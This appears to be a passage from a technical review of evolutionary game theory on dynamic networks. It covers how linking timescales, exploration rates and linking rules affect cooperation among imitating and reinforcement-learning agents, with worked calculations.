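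In the snowdrift game, two cooperators share the cost, so the required loss of links falls from c/b to c/(2b). Above that level, cooperating is the better choice whatever the share of cooperators in the population. Pacheco and colleagues illustrate this with b = 1 and c = 0.8. With random partners, strong selection would leave a third of the population cooperating. With the fast-changing links in their model, even a single cooperator can take over.

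### How high the ratio must be

The calculation assumes that links settle completely between strategy revisions. To see how much this matters, Pacheco and colleagues simulated 100 players in a prisoner's dilemma with b = 1 and c = 0.5. They did 100 runs for each ratio of linking steps to strategy steps, starting each run with a complete network and 50% cooperators, above the predicted threshold of about 35%. The fast-link prediction held even when links changed somewhat more slowly than strategies. It began to fail at about one linking step for every ten strategy steps, and at one for every hundred the population behaved as if the network were fixed. The exact crossover ratio depended on the strength of selection.

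In a harder setting, Santos and colleagues found that cooperators died out when links changed slowly relative to strategies (low W) and eliminated defectors once W exceeded about 4. The 1,000 players started on a random network with 30 links each, and half of them cooperated. The game was the hardest they tried, with a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 2, and selection was weak (β = 0.005). They ran each setting 100 times and counted how often cooperators took over completely. On a fixed network of this kind, the rule that b/c must exceed the number of neighbours would require b/c above 30.

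When a cooperator wants to leave a defector who wants to stay, the two contest the link, and weak selection lets a cooperator with a low payoff escape almost as easily as one with a high payoff. Suppose both have 30 partners, half of them cooperators. At b/c = 2, with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, −1 for being exploited and 2 for exploiting, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector 30. At β = 0.005, the cooperator still wins the contest 46% of the time. If both partners defect, both want to leave, and the contest determines which of them keeps the link and takes it elsewhere.

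Links change more slowly than a ratio of 4 suggests, because each link update concerns one of 15,000 links, whereas each strategy update concerns one of 1,000 players. By the time the average player has reconsidered its strategy once, a simulation at W = 4 has considered only about a quarter of the links. The ratios in different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the reader knows what counts as one update. This also helps explain why the critical ratio rose steadily as Santos and colleagues increased the number of links from 10 to 40 per player. At the same W, a network with 40 links per player has four times as many links as one with 10, so each link is considered a quarter as often.

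Stronger selection also raised the critical ratio. Santos and colleagues held W at 2 and varied selection separately for copying and for the contests over links. Weaker selection in either process let cooperation survive a greater temptation to defect. In the contests, weaker selection reduces the advantage of defectors who have earned high payoffs by exploiting others. Takesue's doubts about the copying rule make the value of 4 less certain, but they do not affect the comparison between slow and fast linking under the same rule.

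Near the critical ratio, the number of partners also varied most between players. Only a few cooperators survived, and since everyone wanted a link with them, they collected far more partners than other players. Because payoffs were summed over partners, this made them attractive to copy. At higher ratios, more cooperators survived and competed for the same links, so the maximum number of partners per player fell again.

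### Where faster linking stops helping

Faster linking can mean that players leave defectors sooner or that they find new partners sooner, and these have different effects. In the example with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, multiplying all formation and death rates by ten leaves the link chances at 0.9 and 0.4. The links settle ten times faster, and cooperation still wins when cooperators make up more than 36% of the population. Doubling only the formation rate, from 0.36 to 0.72, raises the link chances to 0.95 and 0.57. The expected payoff is then 2.84 for mutual cooperation and 2.86 for exploitation, and defectors earn more at every share of cooperators. Their links break at the same rate as before, but they replace lost partners quickly enough that the losses no longer outweigh the gains from exploitation.

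Link changes unrelated to behaviour also harm cooperation. Antonioni and Tomassini (2011), in *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games*, added random link changes to networks in which a few players have very many links. Such networks favour cooperation when they stay fixed. Even moderate fluctuations reduced cooperation considerably, and in the prisoner's dilemma cooperation vanished once links fluctuated as often as players revised their strategies. This happened even though each player's payoffs were summed with no deduction for maintaining links, which is more favourable to cooperators. A high timescale ratio can help cooperation only if link changes respond to what partners do.

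Players can also respond too strongly to payoffs. *Payoff-Driven Coevolution and Oscillatory Dynamics in Hypergraph* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a public goods game on a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two players. Each link is a group, and each cooperator contributes 1 to every group it belongs to. The more a player earns, the more groups it may join. A player with a payoff of 10 may belong to five groups if the sensitivity to payoff, a, is 0.5, and to eight if a is 0.8. Players join groups with high payoffs and leave groups with low ones. A group that has had no cooperators for 1,000 steps dissolves, and a new group forms, mostly from players with high payoffs.

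The simulations began with 1,000 players, half of them cooperators, and 300 groups of three. At each step, one random player could copy a member of one of its groups, and another adjusted its memberships. The timescale ratio in the strict sense was therefore always 1. The parameter *a* controlled how many links a player could have for a given payoff. In the runs that Yao and colleagues followed over time, the multiplication factor *r* ranged from 3 to 6.

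| Sensitivity a | What happened as r rose from 3 to 6 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Cooperation increased, but players belonged to only about one group each |
| 0.5 | About 40% cooperated at r = 3 and far more at r = 4; cooperation died out at higher r |
| 0.8 | Cooperation rose and fell in cycles and did not last at any r |

At a = 0.5 and r = 4, cooperators concentrated in the same groups and belonged to more than 30 of them on average, while many defectors ended up isolated. The resulting gap in payoffs was so large that defectors could no longer invade. Cooperation also survived at a = 0.5 and r = 3, but only because the network broke up, which protected cooperators by leaving them with hardly anyone to play with.

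At high sensitivity, each cycle starts when cooperators earn well and join more groups. The network becomes denser, so defectors reach more cooperators, and players copy the defectors. Payoffs then fall, and players have to give up memberships until the network is sparse again. Small clusters of cooperators survive and earn enough to expand, which restarts the cycle. If the last cooperators disappear during a downturn, the population stays at full defection.

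Yao and colleagues attribute the collapse to more frequent contact between cooperators and defectors. Larger groups are probably another cause. With 300 groups and 1,000 players, groups have 3.3 members on average if everyone belongs to one group, and ten if everyone belongs to three. At r = 4, a cooperator gets back 1.33 for every 1 it contributes in a group of three, but only 0.40 in a group of ten. So when players join more groups, a severe dilemma can appear where there was none, even though r is unchanged. A self-interested learner would contribute in the small groups and stop in the large ones. An imitator may stop in the small groups too, because a defector always earns 1 more than a cooperator from the same group.

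### When linking habits evolve too

All these models fix the linking rule in advance, whereas *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks* (Akçay, 2018) lets evolution shape it. At each step in a population of 100, one individual dies at random and another reproduces, with higher-payoff individuals more likely to do so. The newborn inherits its parent's strategy, apart from rare mutations, and links to its parent. It also links to each of its parent's partners with one probability and to each remaining individual with another, the probability of random linking. A cooperator loses a fixed amount of payoff and provides a fixed total benefit, divided equally among its partners. Reproduction spreads successful types here, as imitation does in the other models.

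With fixed linking probabilities, cooperation lasted as long as random linking was rare, because most links then stayed within families and cooperators mostly helped other cooperators. Akçay then let offspring inherit both linking probabilities with small mutations. In 200 runs with a total benefit of 2, a cost of 0.5 and an initial random-linking probability of 0.001, cooperation typically spread fast and then collapsed. Once nearly everybody cooperates, a link to anyone is likely to bring a benefit, so individuals who link widely do best. As their descendants spread, fewer links stay within families, and defectors can spread again.

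A charge for each link can stop this by penalising indiscriminate linking. But a larger benefit from cooperation makes links more attractive, so a higher charge is needed. At moderate to high charges, raising the benefit first increased cooperation and then reduced it. The charges can also outweigh the gains from cooperation. With a benefit of 2, a population charged 0.4 per link cooperated more than one with no charge, but had lower average fitness.

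The charge on links cannot sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperators give each partner a fixed benefit b at a fixed cost c to themselves. Cooperation can spread only if a link to a cooperator is worth more than the cost of cooperating plus the charge. Whenever that is true, extra links are profitable, so random linking increases and cooperation collapses.

Akçay expects the models of Pacheco and colleagues and of Santos and colleagues to have the same weakness. In a population of cooperators, a player who drops defectors quickly does no better than one who never checks, because there are no defectors to drop. The habit could then fade and leave the population open to defectors. This is a conjecture, since players in his own model cannot choose partners based on the partners' behaviour. Akçay also notes that in models of pairs, a steady supply of new defectors, through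 mutation or immigration, can keep players choosy. His paper leaves open whether this also happens on a network.

*The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* provides a partial test by letting players' speed in changing partners evolve. It reports an arms race between cooperators and defectors. Two defectors never both want to keep their link, and a cooperator wants to leave a defector, so defectors are always searching for partners and evolve to switch faster than cooperators. Cooperators settle into lasting relationships with each other when nobody threatens to exploit them. The defectors' constant movement creates unequal networks, which help cooperators survive, but the defectors' speed also stops cooperators from eliminating them. The two types therefore have different timescale ratios, and a model that gives every player the same ratio rules out this arms race.

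### What the fast-link limit leaves out

In the fast-link limit, a player that changes strategy has the links of its new type at once. With finite speeds, it keeps its old links for a while. Take the example with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, and suppose a player starts to defect when everyone else cooperates. Its chance of a link to each cooperator falls from 0.9 towards 0.4 according to

0.4 + 0.5e^(−0.9t)

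where t is the time since the switch. At first it earns 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 per possible partner, compared with 2.7 for cooperating. Its payoff drops below 2.7 only after about 1.4 time units. If other players compare payoffs before then, they will copy it.

A reinforcement learner can make the same mistake when it learns from its own experience. If it tries defection for one time unit and then evaluates the result, it gets an average payoff of about 3.6 per possible partner and concludes that defection is better. Over ten time units the average is 2.3, and cooperation looks better. For a learner, links change fast only if partners react within the period over which it evaluates its choices.

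The model of fast assortative networks by Russell and colleagues depends more heavily on the limit. Each player has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, and the strength of a link moves towards the average level of its two players at a rate of 1/τ. When τ goes to zero, the strength equals that average at every moment, so links don't depend on the past and any two players with the same level of cooperation have the same links. Russell and colleagues can then replace individuals with a distribution of cooperation levels and derive a single equation, called a mean-field equation, for how that distribution changes in a very large population. This equation cannot represent a new defector who still has a cooperator's partners, or a cooperator who happens to have uncooperative neighbours.

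The main result is a threshold at b = 3c. Below it, the fast network led to about as much cooperation as a fixed complete network, and above it to much more. Suppose everyone cooperates at about the same level m, and one player raises its level by a small amount ε. Each of its links becomes stronger by ε/2, so it receives bmε/2 more from each partner. It also loses cmε on the link's existing strength and cmε/2 on the added strength, so its payoff rises if b exceeds 3c. The number 3 follows from this linking rule, and another rule would give a different threshold.

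The linking rule also raises cooperation when payoffs have no influence on copying. In that case, if half the population starts at full cooperation and half at full defection, Russell and colleagues' formula gives a final level of 61%, compared with 50% on a fixed complete network. Cooperators have more influence because players copy partners in proportion to link strength, and cooperators have stronger links.

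Without noise in strategies, everyone converges on one level of cooperation within the initial range. Noise lets the population move beyond that range. With b = 3 and c = 1, it settled at around 80% cooperation on the fast network and close to full defection on the complete one. Russell and colleagues prove that a settled distribution exists whenever the variance of the noise is above 4. They computed these outcomes with a variance of 0.01, which the proof does not cover, so the evidence for stable cooperation at low noise is numerical.

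At intermediate speeds, a modeller needs equations for the links as well as the strategies, and these equations are only approximate. Lee and colleagues compared two sets of them with simulations of 1,000 players and 5,000 links, starting with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. Each step picks a link between a cooperator and a defector. With probability w, one player copies the other's strategy, and the player copied almost always has the higher payoff. Otherwise, the cooperator drops the defector and links to a random player. A w of 0.1 means an average of nine link updates for each strategy update. The run ends when no links between cooperators and defectors are left.

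When the cost of cooperating was 20% of the benefit, cooperation disappeared once w rose above about 0.4, which means fewer than 1.5 link updates per strategy update. When the cost was 80%, cooperation disappeared at a w of about 0.1. If players only change partners and never strategies, cooperators and defectors separate and the population stays at 50% cooperation. At the lower cost, a moderate rate of strategy updates raised cooperation above 50%, because defectors who had lost partners earned less in total and some copied cooperators before the two groups separated. Very fast relinking cut these contacts too early. Fast relinking also leaves defectors with nobody to copy in Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini's model, where pairs of defectors become trapped.

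The simpler set of equations, the pair approximation, tracks the number of cooperators and the number of links of each kind. It assumes that every player has the average mix of partners for their strategy. The second set, the approximate master equations, counts players separately by strategy, number of links and number of defecting partners. Allowing up to 50 links per player takes 5,202 equations. Even these equations rely on an estimate of what a player's partners earn, because those earnings depend on the partners' own partners.

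Both methods worked well where cooperation would clearly survive or clearly die out. Closer to the boundary, the pair approximation predicted collapse too early. With the cost at 20% of the benefit and w = 0.3, it predicted that cooperation would die out, while the larger set of equations predicted that it would survive, as it did in the simulations. With the cost at 50% and w = 0.1, both sets predicted that cooperators would disappear, but in the simulations they survived. A critical ratio that comes only from approximate equations is therefore least reliable near the critical point, and a modeller should check it there by simulation.

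## Writing equations for agents that reinforce both actions and links

The players in the previous section copied one another, and in most of the models the modeller decided how their links changed. *Coevolutionary networks of reinforcement-learning agents* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2013) gives equations for agents who learn from their own payoffs both whom to play with and how to act. *Replicator Dynamics of Co-Evolving Networks* (Galstyan, Kianercy and Allahverdyan, 2011) had already derived the same equations but solved them only for the links.

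In each round, every agent picks one other agent and one action. Two agents play only if they pick each other. An agent whose choice of partner is not mutual receives the isolation payoff, which is 0 in the examples before the section on isolation.

### From Q-values to a replicator equation

Each agent holds a Q-value for every pair of partner and action. With three agents and two actions, that makes four Q-values per agent. The agent updates them by the rule

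new Q_ij(a) = Q_ij(a) + α[r_ij(a) − Q_ij(a)]

Here Q_ij(a) is agent i's estimate of the reward for picking agent j and taking action a, r_ij(a) is the reward it receives, and α is the learning rate. If the estimate is 1, the reward is 3 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 1.2. These agents ignore later rounds, so each Q-value estimates the reward from a single round.

The agent turns its Q-values into choices by the Boltzmann rule. The probability P_ij(a) of picking partner j and action a is

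P_ij(a) = exp[Q_ij(a)/θ] / (the sum of the same expression over all the agent's options)

The parameter θ is the exploration rate, which most papers call the temperature and write as T. Suppose an agent has two options with Q-values of 2 and 1. At θ = 1 it takes the better one 73% of the time, and at θ = 0.2 more than 99% of the time. As θ approaches zero it always takes the better one, and at very large θ it chooses at random.

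To get from these rules to an equation, Kianercy and Galstyan assume that agents play many rounds between updates and keep their choice probabilities fixed in the meantime. The reward r_ij(a) is then an average, which includes the rounds in which j picks somebody else. Making the time between updates very short gives

dQ_ij(a)/dt = α[r_ij(a) − Q_ij(a)]

Under the Boltzmann rule, an option becomes more likely if its Q-value rises faster than the agent's Q-values do on average. The rule also means that Q_ij(a) equals θ ln P_ij(a) plus a number that is the same for all the agent's options. Substituting this for the Q-values removes them from the equation. After a change in the unit of time, the result is

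dP_ij(a)/dt = P_ij(a){[r_ij(a) − r̄_i] − θ[ln P_ij(a) − m_i]}

where r̄_i is the agent's average reward and m_i is the average of ln P over its options, both weighted by how often it takes each option. The first square bracket makes an option more likely if it pays more than the agent's average. The second is the exploration term. It takes probability away from options the agent already favours and gives it to options it neglects.

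At θ = 0 only the first bracket remains, and the equation has the form of the replicator equation for imitation. Here it describes changes in the share of one agent's choices that goes to each option, rather than in the share of a population that uses each strategy. The general form comes from *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, which found that learners of this kind can behave chaotically even in rock-paper-scissors.

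### One equation for actions and one for links

Kianercy and Galstyan then assume that an agent acts the same way towards all its partners. Let L_ij be the probability that agent i picks agent j, and p_i the probability that agent i cooperates, whoever its partner is. The probability of picking j and cooperating is then L_ij × p_i. Adding up the equation over all partners leaves an equation for actions, and adding it up over both actions leaves one for links:

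dp_i/dt = p_i(1 − p_i){Σ_j L_ij L_ji g_j − θ ln[p_i/(1 − p_i)]}

dL_ij/dt = L_ij{L_ji u_ij − ū_i − θ[ln L_ij − ℓ_i]}

In the equation for actions, L_ij L_ji is the chance that i and j pick each other, and g_j is what i gains in a game with j by cooperating instead of defecting. The sum over j is i's average gain from cooperating, weighted by how often i meets each partner. The exploration term pulls p_i towards one half. The factor p_i(1 − p_i) slows change when the agent nearly always acts the same way.

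In the equation for links, u_ij is the average payoff to i from a game with j. Multiplying it by L_ji, the chance that j picks i back, gives what i can expect from picking j. If this is more than ū_i, i's average payoff per round, i picks j more often. The exploration term, in which ℓ_i is the weighted average of ln L over i's possible partners, evens out i's picks.

The two equations follow from the original learner only with the extra assumption, because an agent with a Q-value for every pair of partner and action would generally learn to treat different partners differently. The equations exactly describe an agent that keeps one list of Q-values for partners and another for actions. Galstyan and colleagues warn that the assumption can remove equilibria, and Kianercy and Galstyan confirm that it removes those where an agent acts differently towards different partners. They also consider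 a separate strategy for every partner unrealistic, because of the mental effort, and suggest a few strategies for different types of partner. In a later model, from *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018), agents learn separately how to act as a host and as a visitor.

### Three agents in a prisoner's dilemma

Kianercy and Galstyan's example uses these payoffs for the row player:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
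|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 4 | 2 |

By cooperating, an agent loses 1 against a cooperator (3 instead of 4) and 2 against a defector (0 instead of 2). Against a partner who cooperates with probability p_j, its gain is therefore g_j = p_j − 2. With no exploration, the equation for actions becomes

dp_i/dt = p_i(1 − p_i) Σ_j L_ij L_ji (p_j − 2)

Since p_j is a probability, p_j − 2 lies between −2 and −1. The link terms are never negative, so cooperation declines in every agent that plays, whatever the network looks like, and the links affect only how fast. If three agents pick each other equally often, each pair meets in a quarter of rounds, and a fall from 90% to 10% cooperation takes 6.0 units of time. If two agents pick only each other, they meet in every round and the same fall takes 3.0 units. Cooperation would still decline if links changed a thousand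 times faster than actions.

Cooperators do become popular in this model. Suppose an agent chooses between a cooperator and a defector who each pick it half the time. If the agent cooperates, it can expect a payoff of 1.5 from picking the cooperator and 0 from picking the defector. If it defects, it can expect 2 from the cooperator and 1 from the defector. Either way, it learns to pick the cooperator more often. But the cooperator's equation for actions doesn't include the benefit of attracting partners, so the cooperator learns that defecting against the partners it already has would give it a higher payoff.

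In other games, the links can change what an agent learns. Kianercy and Galstyan also study a coordination game in which the first action pays 6 if the partner takes the first action and 0 if the partner takes the second, while the second action pays 3 and 2. The gain from taking the first action instead of the second is 5p_j − 2, which is positive if the partner takes the first action more than 40% of the time. Consider an agent with two possible partners, one who always takes the first action and one who never does. Each partner picks the agent half the time. If the agent picks them equally often, its average gain is 0.25 × 3 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25, and it moves towards the first action. If it picks the second partner 70% of the time, the gain is 0.15 × 3 − 0.35 × 2 = −0.25, and it moves towards the second action.

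### Why learners defect where copiers cooperate

Fast-changing links let cooperation win a prisoner's dilemma in the model by Pacheco and colleagues but not in the model here, because players in the two models compare different things. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that the payoffs are 3, 0, 5 and 1, that two cooperators are linked 90% of the time, and that a cooperator and a defector are linked 40% of the time. If nearly everyone cooperates, a cooperator earns 2.7 per possible partner and a defector earns 2. A player who compares these earnings copies the cooperator and soon has a cooperator's links as well.

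In the cooperator's place, one of Kianercy and Galstyan's learners would compare its two actions with its links held fixed. Cooperating gives 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the learner moves towards defection. Its partners later leave, and its payoff falls to 0.4 × 5 = 2. Cooperating with the remaining links would give only 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so defection still looks better. The learner never compares cooperating with many links to defecting with few, which is the comparison that favours cooperation in the copying model.

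In *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, Skyrms and Pemantle combined learned links with copied strategies. Their agents played a stag hunt, in which two stag hunters get 1 each, a stag hunter who meets a rabbit hunter gets nothing, and a rabbit hunter always gets 0.75. Agents learned from past payoffs whom to visit, and occasionally switched to whichever type had done best in the previous round. When the probability of switching was 0.1 per step, everyone ended up hunting stag in 22% of runs. At 0.01, this rose to 71%, because stag hunters had time to find each other before many of them switched to hunting rabbit.

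The result depended on how quickly agents learned their links. Skyrms and Pemantle also started agents with large weights on every possible partner, so new experience had little effect on whom they chose. Fewer than 1% of runs then ended with everyone hunting stag, at either switching probability. So learned links can support a cooperative outcome if strategies spread by copying and change slowly enough. But a cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma always has a reason to switch strategies, unlike a stag hunter who has found other stag hunters.

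### Pairs, stars and the uniform network

Kianercy and Galstyan list four networks that can be equilibria when three agents in the prisoner's dilemma all end up defecting. Two agents may pick only each other and leave the third out. The agents may form a star, in which both outer agents pick the central one and it divides its picks between them. All three may pick each other equally often, which is the uniform network. Or each may pick an agent that does not pick it back, so that no games are played.

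In the uniform network, an agent's chosen partner picks it back only half the time, so the agent earns 1 per round on average. Two agents who pick only each other earn 2 each. The uniform network is an equilibrium, since no agent can do better by changing its picks alone, but it is unstable without exploration. If agent 1 happens to pick agent 2 in 60% of rounds, agent 2 can expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from picking agent 1 and only 1 from picking agent 3. Agent 2 learns to favour agent 1, which gives agent 1 more reason to favour agent 2.

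This process ends in an exclusive pair or a star. The agent at the centre of a star is always picked back, so it earns 2 however it divides its picks. If it divides them 70 to 30 between two outer agents, those agents earn 1.4 and 0.6. The agent earning 0.6 cannot earn more by picking the other outer agent, which never picks it back.

An exclusive pair is slightly less secure, because the excluded agent no longer plays and so no longer learns to defect. Suppose the excluded agent still cooperates half the time and picks agent 1 with probability 0.8. Agent 1 can then expect 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 from picking and exploiting it, compared with 2 from its current partner. If agent 1 switches, the excluded agent starts playing again and learns to defect like the others.

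In simulations with more agents, Kianercy and Galstyan found that populations broke up into separate stars, most of them small. They proved that a star of any size is stable when mutual defection has a higher payoff than isolation, but they did not prove that stars are the only stable networks. In *Reinforcement learning in social networks*, Kious and Tarrès (2016) proved for a simpler model that the network consists of stars in every stable outcome where no agent drops out. Their agents have no actions to choose and pick partners in proportion to the payoffs they have shared so far, and two agents communicate only if they pick each other.

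Mutual consent appears to matter for this result. In one version of Skyrms and Pemantle's model without a game, a visit always succeeds and rewards both sides equally. Three agents who never forget end up dividing their visits evenly, as in the uniform network. When agents gradually discount old payoffs, they mostly form pairs and occasionally a star. If they also make rare random visits, only pairs last, except for one three-agent star when the number of agents is odd.

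Kianercy and Galstyan also show that, without exploration, agents do not settle on mixing two actions, even in games where mixing is an equilibrium. In the coordination game, two agents who both take the first action 40% of the time are indifferent between the actions. If one starts taking it 45% of the time, the other gains 0.25 each time it chooses the first action over the second. Each agent's shift towards the first action then leads the other to take it more often.

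In the snowdrift game with payoffs of 1.5, 1, 2 and 0, two partners who each shovel two thirds of the time are indifferent too. But if one starts to shovel more, the other gains by shovelling less. Eventually one always shovels and the other never does.

### What exploration changes

With exploration, the third term in the link equation keeps pulling an agent's picks back towards an even division. Galstyan and colleagues calculated when this pull is strong enough to hold the uniform network together. For three agents who always earn u when they play, with u positive, the uniform network is stable if

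θ > u/4

For agents who always defect and earn 2, the critical exploration rate is therefore 0.5. But exploring agents sometimes cooperate, and Kianercy and Galstyan's stability formulas account for changes in actions as well as links. With their payoffs and an isolation payoff of 0, the formulas give a critical rate of about 0.375. The rate is lower because an agent who gets more games also learns to defect more consistently, which makes it a worse partner and hinders the growth of exclusive pairs.

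Kianercy and Galstyan report that above the critical rate, the three agents end up in the uniform network from any starting point. The solutions of their equation show that the exploration needed to keep the network open also produces some cooperation.

| Exploration rate θ | Cooperation in the uniform network | Uniform network stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | No |
| 0.4 | 8% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 13% | Yes |
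| 1 | 30% | Yes |

This cooperation occurs because the agents sometimes try the worse action, and they would get higher payoffs by trying it less often. Anyone who measures cooperation among learning agents therefore needs to know how much of it exploration produces by itself. An agent that plays with nobody drifts to 50% cooperation, because the exploration term is then the only one left in its equation for actions.

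In larger groups, the critical rate alone may not determine which network forms. If ten agents always defect and earn 2 per game, the link equation makes the uniform network stable above θ = 2/9, or about 0.22. But at θ = 0.25, five exclusive pairs are also stable, because an agent's partner almost always chooses it back and other agents almost never would. Which network forms then depends on the agents' starting state.

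### When agents stop playing

The isolation payoff matters because it sets the standard against which agents judge a game. Call it u₀. If agent i picks agent j, the two play with probability L_ji, and otherwise i receives u₀. It can therefore expect

L_ji u_ij + (1 − L_ji)u₀ = u₀ + L_ji(u_ij − u₀)

The first u₀ on the right is the same for every partner, so it doesn't affect whom the agent picks. Removing it leaves the link equation with u_ij − u₀ in place of u_ij, so each payoff in the table counts as the game payoff minus the isolation payoff. Kianercy and Galstyan also describe the effect as a subtraction, but their printed formula adds the isolation payoff, and the signs in their stability conditions vary.

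Subtracting the isolation payoff, u₀, from all four payoffs leaves the difference between cooperating and defecting unchanged. It therefore cannot stop agents who play from learning to defect, but a high enough u₀ can stop them from playing. Defectors in the example keep their links if u₀ is below 2, the payoff for mutual defection. If u₀ is above 2, they earn more alone, and the only stable networks are those in which no two agents choose each other. With three agents, the first picks the second, the second picks the third and the third picks the first. Galstyan and colleagues found the same triangle in rock-paper-scissors when the average payoff was negative.

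Suppose the isolation payoff is 2.25 and two agents both cooperate with probability p, so that each earns 2 + p² per game on average. They prefer playing to isolation as long as p is above one half, but p falls as they play. Once it drops below one half, they learn to avoid each other and end up with 2.25 each, although two cooperators would earn 3 each. Without exploration, p then stays where it was when the games stopped, so reporting it as the level of cooperation would be misleading because the agents no longer play.

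Exploration can keep some games going even then. Galstyan and colleagues' calculation implies that, for three agents with a negative net payoff per game, the uniform network is stable if the exploration rate θ exceeds half the loss. With u₀ = 3, mutual defection has a net payoff of −1, so three agents who always defect would still choose each other equally often if θ were above 0.5.

### Limits of the equations

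Kianercy and Galstyan's agents don't remember what a particular partner did in the last round, so they cannot follow Tit-for-Tat or Out-for-Tat, though they can learn that choosing a partner gives a low average payoff. *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (Weng and Lee, 2025) simulates agents who can act differently towards each neighbour, remember whether both, one or neither of them cooperated last time, and take future rewards into account. These agents also learn when to drop a neighbour. When they could drop neighbours every round, more than 90% of actions were cooperative in most games where b was at least about 6.6 times c.

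Some of that cooperation may come from the linking rule. Only a cooperator facing a defector could drop a neighbour, and agents looked for new neighbours who behaved like themselves, which favours cooperators. But cooperation also stayed high when new neighbours were random, except when agents could change neighbours only every 100 rounds. The memory of past moves may also have contributed, so the result does not show that learned links alone can sustain cooperation.

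Using averaged rewards causes a different problem. It in effect assumes that an agent updates all its Q-values at the same rate, whereas an ordinary Q-learner updates only the Q-value for the choice it has just made. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, compared the replicator equation with ordinary Q-learners for a pair of agents in a prisoner's dilemma. The equation settled within a few hundred steps. In one run with ordinary Q-learners who valued future rewards, the agents seemed for about two million steps to have learned to cooperate, but then they stopped cooperating and their behaviour began to oscillate.

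When the agents ignored future rewards, as Kianercy and Galstyan's do, they took a different path from the one the equation predicts but ended near the same point, at about 23% cooperation. The equation may therefore predict where such learners end up better than how they get there. The discrepancy could be larger with more agents. With ten, each agent has 18 Q-values, and an agent that has nearly settled on one partner rarely updates the 16 for the others. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) mentions a remedy, which is to make updates larger for choices the agent makes less often.

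The full analysis covers only three agents, and the general results on exploration for many agents assume a fixed network. In *Convergence and Connectivity*, Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025) prove that Q-learning on a fixed network leads to a single equilibrium if every agent's exploration rate exceeds a bound, which depends on the payoffs and tends to rise with the number of links. In their simulations, even 200 agents converged at low exploration rates if each had few links. These results do not give a comparable bound for agents that also learn their links.

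The most important restriction for cooperation is that partners keep their choices fixed while an agent collects its average reward. An agent that tries defecting therefore doesn't learn during that period that its partners would leave. If partners could respond, cooperating would still lower the agent's payoff by c in that round, as it does in Russell and colleagues' model of partner selection, but better partners in later rounds can make up for the loss.

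## Calculating when leaving defectors makes cooperation pay for a learner

Kianercy and Galstyan's learners consider only the reward from a single round. Russell, Leung and Turrini study agents who judge a move by everything they earn from that round to the end of an episode with a fixed number of rounds, H, so losing a good partner counts against defecting.

Each agent in a large population cooperates with probability x in every round and with every partner. In each episode, one random agent plays H rounds, starting with a random partner. After each round, it either keeps its partner or draws a new one from the whole population, depending on the linking rule. Only this agent learns from the episode. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma with benefit b and cost c, with c added to every entry, so a cooperator gets b or 0 and a defector gets b + c or c. Nobody sits out a round, so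 adding c does not change which move gives the higher payoff.

The agents use REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. After an episode, the agent adjusts the probability of each move it made in proportion to the rewards that followed. On average, x changes at the rate

dx/dt = 2αx²(1 − x)²ΔG

where α is the learning rate and ΔG is the total advantage of cooperating. For each round, this is how much more the agent can expect to earn from then on if it cooperates in that round instead of defecting. ΔG is the sum over all H rounds. The other factors are never negative, so agents learn to cooperate more if ΔG is positive and less if it is negative.

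### Two rounds by hand

Suppose the agents' probabilities of cooperating follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, a hump-shaped curve with a mean of 50% and few agents near either end. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.05. A partner who has just cooperated is probably one of the more cooperative agents, and has a 60% chance of cooperating again, compared with a 40% chance of cooperating for a partner who has just defected.

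Under Out-for-Tat, an agent that cooperates in the first round keeps its partner only if the partner cooperates too, which happens half the time. A partner it keeps cooperates in the next round with probability 0.6 and a new partner with probability 0.5, so the average is 0.55. An agent that defects in the first round always gets a new partner, so the probability is 0.5. Cooperating therefore raises the next partner's chance of cooperating by 0.05, which equals the variance.

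This holds for any population. Let μ and V be the mean and variance of the probability of cooperating. After the agent cooperates, a partner who cooperates with probability y stays with probability y and is otherwise replaced by an average agent. The next partner therefore cooperates with probability y² + (1 − y)μ, which averages to μ + V across the population. After the agent defects, the next partner cooperates with probability μ.

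Cooperating in the first round thus costs c and brings in bV in the second. Cooperating in the second round costs c again, and there is no later round in which to recover it. The total advantage is

ΔG = bV − 2c

With b = 3 and c = 0.1, as in Russell and colleagues' simulations, this is 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, so on average these agents learn to defect. The formula is the assortment condition from the first section applied to one learner. The agent's behaviour makes no difference to its first partner and a difference of V to its second, so its assortment averages V/2 over the two rounds. For cooperation to pay, this average must exceed c/b.

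The same calculation works for the other linking rules.

| Rule | Next partner's chance of cooperating if the agent cooperates | If it defects | ΔG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-for-Tat | 55% | 50% | −0.05 |
| Reverse Out-for-Tat | 50% | 45% | −0.05 |
| Always stay | 50% | 50% | −0.2 |
| Always switch | 50% | 50% | −0.2 |

If partners always stay or always switch, an agent's action doesn't affect how its next partner treats it. In the first case it meets the same partner, who does not react, and in the second it meets a random new one. Cooperating therefore lowers its payoff by c in every round with no later gain, so ΔG is −Hc. Russell and colleagues prove that the average equation then leads to full defection from any continuous starting distribution.

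That proof applies to agents whose whole strategy is one probability. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) studies gradient learners in repeated games with many equilibria. It reports that when partner choice is flexible, brief encounters in a large population can lead selfish learners to optimal payoffs, even where learning in stable pairs does not.

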